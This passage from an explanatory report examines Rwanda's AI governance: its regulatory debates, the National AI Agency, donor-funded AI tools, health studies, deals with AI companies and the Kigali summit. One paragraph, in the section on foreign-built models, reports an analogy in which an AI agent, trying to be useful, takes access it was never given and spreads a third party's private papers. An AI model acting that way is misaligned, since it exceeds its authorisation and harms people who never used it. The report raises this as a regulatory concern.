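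### Where the two sides disagree

Ingabire's record on data is a problem for the claim that rules should follow use. Rwanda passed its data protection law before it had built the national data hub, and Ingabire presents this as foresight. A defender of the claim could reply that the misuse of personal data looks similar in most sectors, while an AI system's errors depend on its task. That is a good reason not to set an accuracy standard for AI lesson planners in advance, but a weaker reason to delay general duties, such as assessing a system before deployment and recording its failures, because lawmakers can require these without knowing the particular harm beforehand. Much of what Mugisha proposes consists of such general duties, and the central bank already asks something similar of financial institutions.

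Learning from use also works only if somebody records what goes wrong, and the National AI Policy's published plan doesn't provide for that. Officials could use a tool for years and gain little of the evidence Ingabire's method relies on. Waiting for evidence is reasonable when mistakes are small and reversible, but a mistake by a diagnostic tool or a self-driving car may kill someone before officials have any evidence of a problem.

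Models built abroad are a harder problem for both sides. A Rwandan regulator can test how often a health tool makes mistakes in Kinyarwanda and require a nurse to check its advice. It can't easily find out what dangerous abilities the underlying model has, or how its developer tested it. In October 2026, OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, disclosed problems with its AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks themselves. Carl Mabuka then described a related danger on allAfrica, using the example of a new house help who has a key to your home. Trying to be useful, she finds the key to your neighbour's gate, photographs the private papers of the neighbour, who never hired her, and shares them with the whole estate. Similarly, an agent working for a user in another country could harm Rwandans who never deployed it, and a rule for Rwandan deployments would not protect them.

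A Rwandan AI Act would have much the same limit. Parliament could impose duties on foreign developers, but Rwanda is a small market and would struggle to enforce them alone. On this point Ingabire's global compact is more promising than Mugisha's Act, if governments agree on its terms and the developers' home countries enforce it.

Responsibility for enforcement in Rwanda is split among several bodies. According to the June 2024 allAfrica article, the Rwanda Information Society Authority is responsible for ensuring compliance with data protection law, but the law itself gives that job to the NCSA. RR Associates describes RURA as overseeing the ethical framework for AI in finance, where the central bank now has its own guidelines. Cabinet then added the National AI Agency, which allAfrica reported is to accelerate AI's "development, innovation, adoption, investment, and governance". Mugisha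 thinks the agency can bring people together and guide strategy, but doubts that it can compel a company to do anything. If it gained that power, it would be policing products whose adoption it was supposed to speed up. Kenya's proposed independent commissioner might avoid that conflict.

Use-case regulation needs an enforcer as much as an AI Act does. If a diagnostic tool began missing cases of malaria, someone would need the authority to make a private clinic stop using it. The revised ICT law could assign that authority, since the ministry intends the law to redefine the regulators' roles. For now, the central bank is the clearest example of a Rwandan body that can both write AI rules and supervise the companies that must follow them.

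## What has been carried out since 2023

By December 2026 Rwanda had created a National AI Agency, attracted donor money for AI tools in clinics, schools and farming, and hosted a continental summit. There is much less evidence that the tools have reached many people or helped them. "Readiness is not the same as delivery," Ingabire told The New Times in June 2026.

### What became of the Responsible AI Office

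Victor Muvunyi told The New Times in June 2024 that MINICT had an AI office. But two years later, Ingabire said that several institutions were doing AI work and none had "a single mandate" to drive it nationally.

Both statements can be true, because an office inside one ministry can give advice without authority over the Ministry of Education or the Rwanda Information Society Authority (RISA), which lead much of the plan. The 2024 article also described RISA as responsible for implementing the policy, which was supposed to be the office's job. Muvunyi gave no details of the office's staff, budget or powers. Most likely the office existed but was too weak to coordinate the plan, and the new agency is the government's second attempt at coordination.

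### The National AI Agency

Cabinet approved the agency on 8 June 2026. Its mandate covers the use of AI in government, research, skills, ethics and safety, industry growth, commercialisation and international work. Ingabire told The New Times that it would address five problems:

- slow implementation of AI projects
- limited access to data that is ready for AI use
- too little computing infrastructure
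- difficulty attracting talent
- too little investment in a Rwandan AI industry

The 2023 policy was meant to address all of these, so the list also shows how much remains to be done. The agency will help ministries choose where to use AI and move projects past the experimental stage. It will offer companies partnerships, expertise and possibly shared infrastructure.

Ingabire said the agency would build on C4IR Rwanda rather than replace it. In her account, C4IR Rwanda works on policy, regulatory experiments and bringing interested parties together, while the agency handles infrastructure, talent, commercialisation and large-scale deployment. The division is less clear in practice, because C4IR Rwanda was already hosting the government's main deployment programme and the agency's responsibility for ethics and safety overlaps with the centre's governance work. A New Times editorial on allAfrica,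 *Rwanda's AI Agency Is Timely, but Delivery Will Matter Most* (2026), warned against duplicating existing efforts and called for measurable goals and adequate funding.

On 27 October Kagame appointed three senior officials, according to allAfrica's *National Ai Agency Gets New Leaders* (2026). Olivier Twagirayezu, the chief operations officer, had directed the Rwanda AI Scaling Hub since 2025, after five years at Smart Africa. Jessica Ingabire, the chief delivery officer, has a master's degree in technology and policy from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and was an analyst in the Office of the President from 2018 to 2020. Robert Kayinamura became chief strategy and partnerships officer. Twagirayezu's experience should help the agency take over work already in progress. None of the three titles refers to safety or ethics, although the agency may give that work to someone else.

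Nkurunziza reported in June that the government had not yet published the agency's structure or timetable. The October appointments filled in part of the structure, but two weeks later Moses Mugisha expressed doubt on allAfrica about the agency's power to compel compliance.

### The AI Scaling Hub and its tools

C4IR Rwanda hosts the Rwanda AI Scaling Hub, its deployment programme. The Gates Foundation announced plans for four such hubs in Africa in April 2025, chose Rwanda for the first and committed $7.5 million over three years. That October, Yves Iradukunda, minister of state at MINICT, told senators funding had reached $17.5 million, or about Rwf25 billion, according to The New Times' *Key projects as Rwanda's AI hub funding rises to Rwf25bn* (2025). allAfrica later attributed the money to "partners such as" the foundation, so there may be other donors.

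The new total is equivalent to 23 per cent of the $76.5 million that the National AI Policy's five-year plan needed. It is also more than 14 times the $1.2 million that The New Times had reported as funded in 2023. This is real progress, though some of the hub's spending may fall outside the plan, and the money follows the interests of a foundation that works mainly on health and development. Part of it will support local start-ups. The hub began with five main projects:

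| Project | Main users | What the tool should do |
|---|---|---|
| Telemedicine | Rural and low-income patients | Assess symptoms, give advice in Kinyarwanda and direct people to care |
| Medicine supply | Rwanda Medical Supply | Forecast demand, compare prices and reduce shortages |
| Ultrasound | Nurses and midwives | Estimate the stage of a pregnancy and identify high-risk cases in under ten minutes |
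| Farming advice | Smallholder farmers | Advise on crops, pests, soil and markets by phone |
| Learning assessment | Primary school teachers | Mark photographed English and mathematics answers and find gaps in learning |

Iradukunda expected the first tools to be operating in 2026. In June that year, allAfrica reported that the government and its partners were still supporting the tools' development, and did not say how many patients, farmers or schools were using them. For the learning tool, the government pointed to similar systems in India that had completed 6.23 million assessments in a year. That suggests such a tool can work on a large scale, but it doesn't show that children learned more.

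In March 2025, the government also announced a wider plan to develop 50 AI applications across health care, education, agriculture and public administration, as Hanyurwimfura notes. Such a target encourages building tools whether or not they work well.

### Measured results in health care

The best measurements come from research on community health workers, who treat common illnesses in Rwandan villages and have limited clinical training. For *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low resource settings*, Rutunda, Williams and colleagues collected more than 5,000 questions from these workers and compared local clinicians' answers with those of several large language models, the type of AI behind chatbots.

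The models beat the clinicians on all 11 measures of quality. The two best, Gemini-2 and GPT-4o, averaged about 4.5 out of 5, and Gemini-2 outscored local general practitioners by an average of 0.83 points. Each answer cost less than one five-hundredth as much as a clinician's. The models did slightly worse in Kinyarwanda but still outscored the clinicians. Newer models have since replaced Gemini-2 and GPT-4o, so the results probably understate what AI can now do on this task.

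But the researchers were comparing answers to questions, and a health worker who fails to notice a symptom will not ask about it. In July 2025 PATH, a global health organisation, began a trial with C4IR Rwanda and several universities that comes closer to ordinary care. PATH's *New study examines how generative AI can assist community health workers* (2025) describes the trial as "silent", meaning that the AI does not influence the patient's treatment. This protects patients from bad advice, but it also means the trial cannot show whether health workers would follow the AI's recommendations. The protocol, *Assessing the potential utility of large language models*, set a sample of 800 recorded consultations in two districts, mainly to test whether AI could improve decisions about which patients to refer to a health facility. The researchers expected results in late 2025.

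In February 2025, five months before the trial began, Ingabire credited an AI tool for community health workers with improving efficiency and minimising the number of referrals a patient needed, The New Times reported. The trial measures whether each referral decision was appropriate, because fewer referrals are a benefit only if the patients who stay in the village don't need a hospital.

### The Kinyarwanda language model

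Many of these tools depend on AI that works in Kinyarwanda. In Paris that month, Ingabire said start-ups working with the government had raised a Kinyarwanda language model's accuracy from "about 16 per cent to about 86 per cent" in around eight months. The New Times did not report which model she meant, what task it performed or how it was tested.

Without those details, the 86 per cent figure is hard to interpret. If it was the share of words the model transcribed correctly from speech, about one word in seven was wrong. That error rate might be acceptable when a farmer asks about rain, but it would be dangerous when a patient asks about a dose. If the task was translation, the score would depend heavily on how the testers judged a correct answer. The claim suggests fast progress from a very low starting point, but it is not evidence that the model was ready for clinics.

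Rutunda and colleagues found that foreign general-purpose models already handled health questions in Kinyarwanda fairly well. A Rwandan model may therefore be more useful for speech, for lower costs or for keeping sensitive data in the country.

### Agreements with AI companies

Rwanda's broadest published agreement with an AI developer is a three-year memorandum of understanding with Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models. The memorandum, signed on 17 February 2026, formalised an education partnership from November 2025, which included 2,000 Claude Pro licences for educators, AI training for public servants and a learning companion for students in eight African countries.

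According to Anthropic, government developers will get Claude, its coding tool Claude Code, training, and credits for using the models in other software. The company will also support the Ministry of Health's plan to eliminate cervical cancer and its efforts to reduce malaria and maternal deaths. The Ministry of ICT and Innovation's account, *Government of Rwanda and Anthropic strengthen partnership to advance AI*, describes much the same terms.

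The agreement sets no fixed numerical targets, according to The New Times' *Rwanda-Anthropic AI deal targets health, education gains*. Elizabeth Kelly, Anthropic's head of beneficial deployments, told the newspaper that success would be measured against Rwanda's own development benchmarks. This keeps the work tied to national priorities, but it will make the agreement's contribution hard to judge. Malaria could fall because of better bed nets or a dry year, and the national figures wouldn't show whether Claude had helped.

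Three days later, in New Delhi, Ingabire set a condition for foreign companies using Rwandan data. The agreement appears to meet much of it, since it includes training and Kelly promised to develop applications with government teams. Neither Anthropic nor the ministry said in its announcement whether the company could train its models on data from Rwandan clinics or schools, how much the credits were worth, or who would pay for the tools after three years.

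OpenAI is involved through Horizons1000, a health programme it launched with the Gates Foundation. The partners committed $50 million over two years, according to Devdiscourse's *AI-Powered Health Initiative*. Andrew Muhire, a senior health ministry official, said the aim in Rwanda was to complement clinicians' judgment and relieve an overburdened system. The country has about one health worker per 1,000 patients, while the recommended number is four. The same article reported concern about the tools' reliance on English.

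### The Kigali summit and the $60 billion fund

Rwanda hosted the first Global AI Summit on Africa on 3 and 4 April 2025, with more than 1,000 participants, according to The New Times' *What the Africa Declaration on Artificial Intelligence means*. The summit ended with the Africa Declaration on Artificial Intelligence, whose signatories promised to train AI specialists, build computing centres under African control, share data and favour African suppliers when buying AI. They also endorsed a scientific panel to study AI's risks and benefits. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Responsible AI in Africa* (2025) records that one of the summit's panels discussed an African AI safety institute.

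Reports differ on how many countries signed the declaration. Nkurunziza wrote that leaders from 54 African countries had endorsed it. AI Expo Africa's *Africa Declaration on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists 54 signatories, but only 52 are states. The other two are the African Union and Smart Africa. The Democratic Republic of the Congo and Tanzania are not on the list. The Star's *Milestone as Qhala launches Africa AI Declaration at global summit* (2025) correctly gives "54 signatories, including the African Union", and the figure of 54 countries probably comes from a misreading of that count. Ministers and officials signed the text.

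The declaration's largest promise was a $60 billion Africa AI Fund, drawing on public, private and philanthropic money. The declaration did not specify contributions or set a deadline. In January 2026 the fund remained "largely on paper", according to News Ghana's *Africa's US$60 Billion AI Dream Confronts Governance Reality* (2026). That article has errors, including naming the Democratic Republic of the Congo as a signatory, but its criticism that the fund lacked a binding formula for contributions matches the declaration's text.

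Others have since started or proposed schemes separate from the Kigali fund. The African Development Bank and the UN Development Programme (UNDP) were moving their AI 10 Billion Initiative into delivery in October 2026 (Whitehead, 2026, *AfDB and UNDP Move AI 10 Billion Initiative From Launch to Delivery*). A month later the bank's former president, Akinwumi Adesina, proposed another $10 billion fund to anchor a wider $50 billion effort (Whitehead, 2026, *Adesina Proposes $10bn Fund to Put Africa at the Front*). He would have had less reason to propose a new fund if the Kigali fund had been investing on the promised scale.

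Smart Africa's board, which Kagame chairs, formally established the Africa AI Council in November 2025, according to a press release on allAfrica, *The Smart Africa's Board Unveils the inaugural Africa AI Council* (2025). Ingabire is one of seven ministers on the council. Its eight independent members represent organisations including the Gates Foundation, Orange, Microsoft and Google (Biometric Update, *Major AI, DPI initiatives to support Africa single digital market unveiled*). These members bring expertise and possibly money, but some of their employers also sell AI and cloud services to African governments.

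The council first met in person in Barcelona in early 2026. Wolfenden (2026), in *Smart Africa Highlights Key Outcomes from Africa AI Council's First In-Person Meeting*, reported progress on coordinating policy, training and partnerships, but no specific decision or sum of money. On 1 December, Smart Africa and the Digital Impact Alliance launched another body, the AI Leaders Collective, which aims to turn Africa's AI priorities into results, according to Africapreneurs' *Smart Africa and DIAL Launch the AI Leaders Collective* (2026).

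### Talent, data, computing and finance

UNDP's April 2026 brief, *Assessing Rwanda's Potential in Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Innovation*, praises Rwanda's institutions and its 4G network, which covers more than 95 per cent of its territory. It also identifies shortages of advanced talent, usable data, affordable computing and finance that are holding the country back. UNDP runs programmes in Rwanda and supports its assessment with few measurements, but Rwandan founders and engineers describe the same problems from experience.

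Carl Mabuka, head of AI at a small software company, once needed someone to adapt a language model to Kinyarwanda. He could think of two people in Kigali, and neither had any time left that year. In allAfrica's *From Policy to People* (2026), he writes that a good engineer can earn as much in a month working remotely for a Berlin company as a local contract pays in a quarter. Mabuka sees such remote work as a leak, although it counts as a success under the National AI Policy. He acknowledges that his company would benefit from having more engineers to hire from. Universities have responded to the shortage. Hanyurwimfura reports that the University of Rwanda has added AI and machine learning to its courses, but he still considers the national supply of specialists insufficient.

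UNDP found that AI literacy among policymakers, regulators and public managers was "still emerging", which could slow oversight. This is a problem for use-case regulation, which relies on these officials' judgment.

Jean Marc Ntirushwa, the founder of Incuti AI, described difficulty getting data for the tool, which digitizes handwritten text for Kinyarwanda speakers. He said in allAfrica's *Early-Stage Startups Highlight Gaps New Ai Agency Could Solve* (2026) that public and private institutions often refuse access to paper records because they consider them confidential. Some refusals may be right, since records can contain personal information. The policy's proposed data-sharing protocols should have given institutions a way to tell which records they could release.

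Computing is expensive because Rwanda has few of the specialised chips used to train AI models, so start-ups and universities often rent capacity abroad. Another founder, Samuel Mizero, also complained to allAfrica about electricity costs. Esther Kunda, MINICT's director general of innovation and emerging technologies, replied that the agency would coordinate shared computing and connect start-ups with public bodies that need their products. She said it would not compete with start-ups by building everything itself.

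UNDP reports that investors are often unfamiliar with AI companies and their long development times, and it recommends a dedicated fund for AI and other advanced technology. The policy had already assigned MINICT to create an AI investment fund, so the ministry appears not to have met this need yet.

### What readiness rankings measure

In 2024 Rwanda ranked 78th in the world for AI readiness, up six places in a year, and third in sub-Saharan Africa, according to the French Embassy in Rwanda. It ranked 51st for government, 108th for technology and 118th for data and infrastructure. These rankings predate the AI Scaling Hub and the National AI Agency, so they do not measure the effect of either.

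Such rankings are useful for comparing countries' institutions and infrastructure, but they measure the conditions for using AI, not the results of using it. Hanyurwimfura attributes Rwanda's high position in the 2023 index partly to its early adoption of an AI policy. A government can therefore rise in the rankings by publishing a plan it has not yet carried out, and it can fall simply because other countries improve faster. The separate scores are more informative than the overall rank. The large gap between Rwanda's government and infrastructure scores in 2024 fits what Rwandan founders were still saying two years later.
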